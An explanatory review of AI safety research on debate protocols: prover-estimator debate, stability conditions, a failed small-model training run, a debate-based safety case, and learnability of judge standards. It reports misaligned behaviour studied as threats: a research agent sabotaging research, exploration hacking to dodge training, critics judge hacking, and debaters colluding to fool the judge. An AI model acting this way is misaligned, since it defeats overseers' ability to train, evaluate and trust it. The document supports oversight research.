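*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in the original debate game. Suppose a proposer claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But it can't say which one, because finding a factor could be infeasible for any computer. This is an *obfuscated argument*, and the critic usually loses to it in the original game.

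In prover–estimator debate, the critic gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The proposer must then pick a claim and say whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. The critic can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, while still holding that one of them must contain one. The proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the critic is off by only 0.1. If the proposer divides that range into ten more, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The proposer's reward depends on the size of these errors, so its reward is very small.

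The method also rejects some sound arguments, because it needs arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each part changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of changing the conclusion. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 100, so the same 1% could overturn it completely. If the proposer cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even if the answer is right.

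The guarantee applies to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here the proposer) commits to a strategy and the other plays a best response to it. If the proposer can answer every claim that comes up, and its arguments are almost always stable, it answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at any approximate equilibrium of this kind. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

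The theorem requires training to come close enough to equilibrium that neither player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the permitted gain is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, on a scale from −1 to 1. If payoffs in single debates had a standard deviation of 0.5, researchers would need about 650 million debates before a gain that small reached twice its standard error. The bound comes from a worst-case proof, and training may well succeed even if players could gain much more. But no current experiment comes close to checking the theorem's condition.

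The proof also doesn't show how to train the critic. It shows that a good enough critic exists and needs only modestly more computation than the proposer, as long as each claim has few parts. Each extra part multiplies the bound on the critic's size by about eight. The procedure for constructing this critic uses the true answers at every step, so, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody can run it on the questions that debate is meant for.

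For experiments, they recommend several critic updates for each proposer update, so that the proposer always learns against something close to a best response. Kenton and colleagues instead trained both roles at once on shared weights. Every critic update then also changes the proposer, so the proposer can't be held fixed while the critic catches up. Following the recommendation would probably take two separate models and about twice the memory.

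Extra critic training could also do harm. The theorem assumes that human judgment is correct on the simplest claims, where each debate ends. If the judge prefers long or aggressive attacks, a critic closer to its best response may just be better at judge hacking. This happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

### A failed attempt with small models

Guan and Hou tried to train models in prover–estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. Both players started as 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models with separate weights. Following the theory, they updated the critic at every iteration and the proposer only at every fifth. Larger language models voted on whether each of the simplest claims was true.

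Guan and Hou's summary describes degenerate strategies, but their measurements show that the proposer hardly learned at all, so it can't have learned much about exploiting its opponent. It received only about 20 updates over at most 100 iterations. Its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou acknowledged that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same.

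The critic did little better, with accuracy that fluctuated around 60%. In a sample debate, it gave every claim a probability near 0.5, even though it could read the passage. The proposer's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Runs with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters were also noisy, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

In the theory, the critic's reward is the negative of the proposer's, which makes the game zero-sum. Guan and Hou instead trained the critic to match the checking models' verdicts, so their game was not zero-sum. Their debates also had few levels, which left little room for the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to defeat, and the checking models' verdicts were noisy.

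Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argued that small scale was not the only cause. Their runs can't distinguish the effects of this mismatch from those of small scale, but do show that good incentives are useless if the models can't yet do the game's basic tasks, such as dividing a claim into relevant parts. Guan and Hou suggest teaching the critic to give sensible probabilities before the two sides compete. Whether capable models would reach the equilibrium remains untested.

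### Evidence that training has finished

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument requires training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither side could gain much from any other strategy. It also requires that equilibrium to produce mostly correct answers, training to continue during use so that the error rate stays low, and a setting in which a few errors can't cause a disaster.

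Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that training reaches the equilibrium. Researchers can see that returns from training are falling, but this only suggests a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. A very different strategy might still win. Buhl and colleagues note that Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table can be solved quickly, but they consider this weak evidence because debate is a much larger game.

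Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a certain type of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The two sides could then look stable for years of further training. Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that the models are not avoiding high-reward strategies in this way, but say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.

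One of their suggestions is to hold the proposer fixed and keep training the critic. If the proposer's win rate falls from 60% to 58%, it was probably close to its best, but if it falls to 30%, the apparent equilibrium was false. This is in effect an exploitability test, which the debate experiments lack. The test can still miss a false equilibrium if the critic also avoids the winning strategy, which seems more likely when both roles share weights.

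Another suggestion is to use best-of-N selection to check how thoroughly training has explored. Researchers could sample many arguments from a model they trust and measure how much reward the best ones earn. If these earn more than the trained debater's arguments, training has missed some better arguments. Selection would again stand in for further training, but it would only have to give a lower bound on what exploration could find, which it can do even if it misses most of the rare arguments.

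### Learning the judge's standards

Most theory about debate assumes that the debaters already know what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* drops this assumption. In its model, the debaters answer a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict after each debate. They have to work out the judge's standards and the correct answers as they go.

One of its examples shows how much harm a passive critic can do. The same yes-or-no question recurs, and the proposer has two possible arguments, one sound and one unsound. The judge gives the correct verdict on the sound argument whatever the critic replies, but follows the critic on the unsound one. The proposer has no information about which answer is right or which argument is sound, so it picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and discards them after a loss.

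The proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument one time in four. If the critic always endorses the proposer's answer, the proposer wins every round and keeps both. Over 1,000 rounds, it makes at least 250 mistakes on average. If the critic always contradicts the proposer, the proposer finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 losses.

The endorsing critic is optimal by a standard measure, the worst-case number of losses, because every critic loses every round against a perfect proposer. The paper therefore proposes that debaters minimise *regret*, which for the critic counts only the losses it could have avoided. It proves that the proposer's mistakes never exceed the two players' combined regret.

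Ordinary reinforcement learning would not leave the critic indifferent in this way, because it rewards the critic for the debates it wins. But a frozen critic that tends to concede behaves much like the endorsing critic. A proposer facing it can keep giving wrong answers forever and still win every debate, so the verdicts will not reveal the problem.

The paper also questions whether the debaters should compete at all. In another example, opposing debaters that minimise regret can get half the answers wrong, while debaters that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. That comparison assumes that cooperating debaters are trying to find the truth, but two misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

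In this model of debate, each wrong verdict from the judge can cause several mistakes, in proportion to how hard the judge's standards are to learn. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is normally shown the correct answers, a small number of false answers adds only about the same number of mistakes, and the learner's error rate settles near the rate of false answers. The debate result describes the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving while its judge rejected more and more correct solutions, so errors in practice can be much less harmful.
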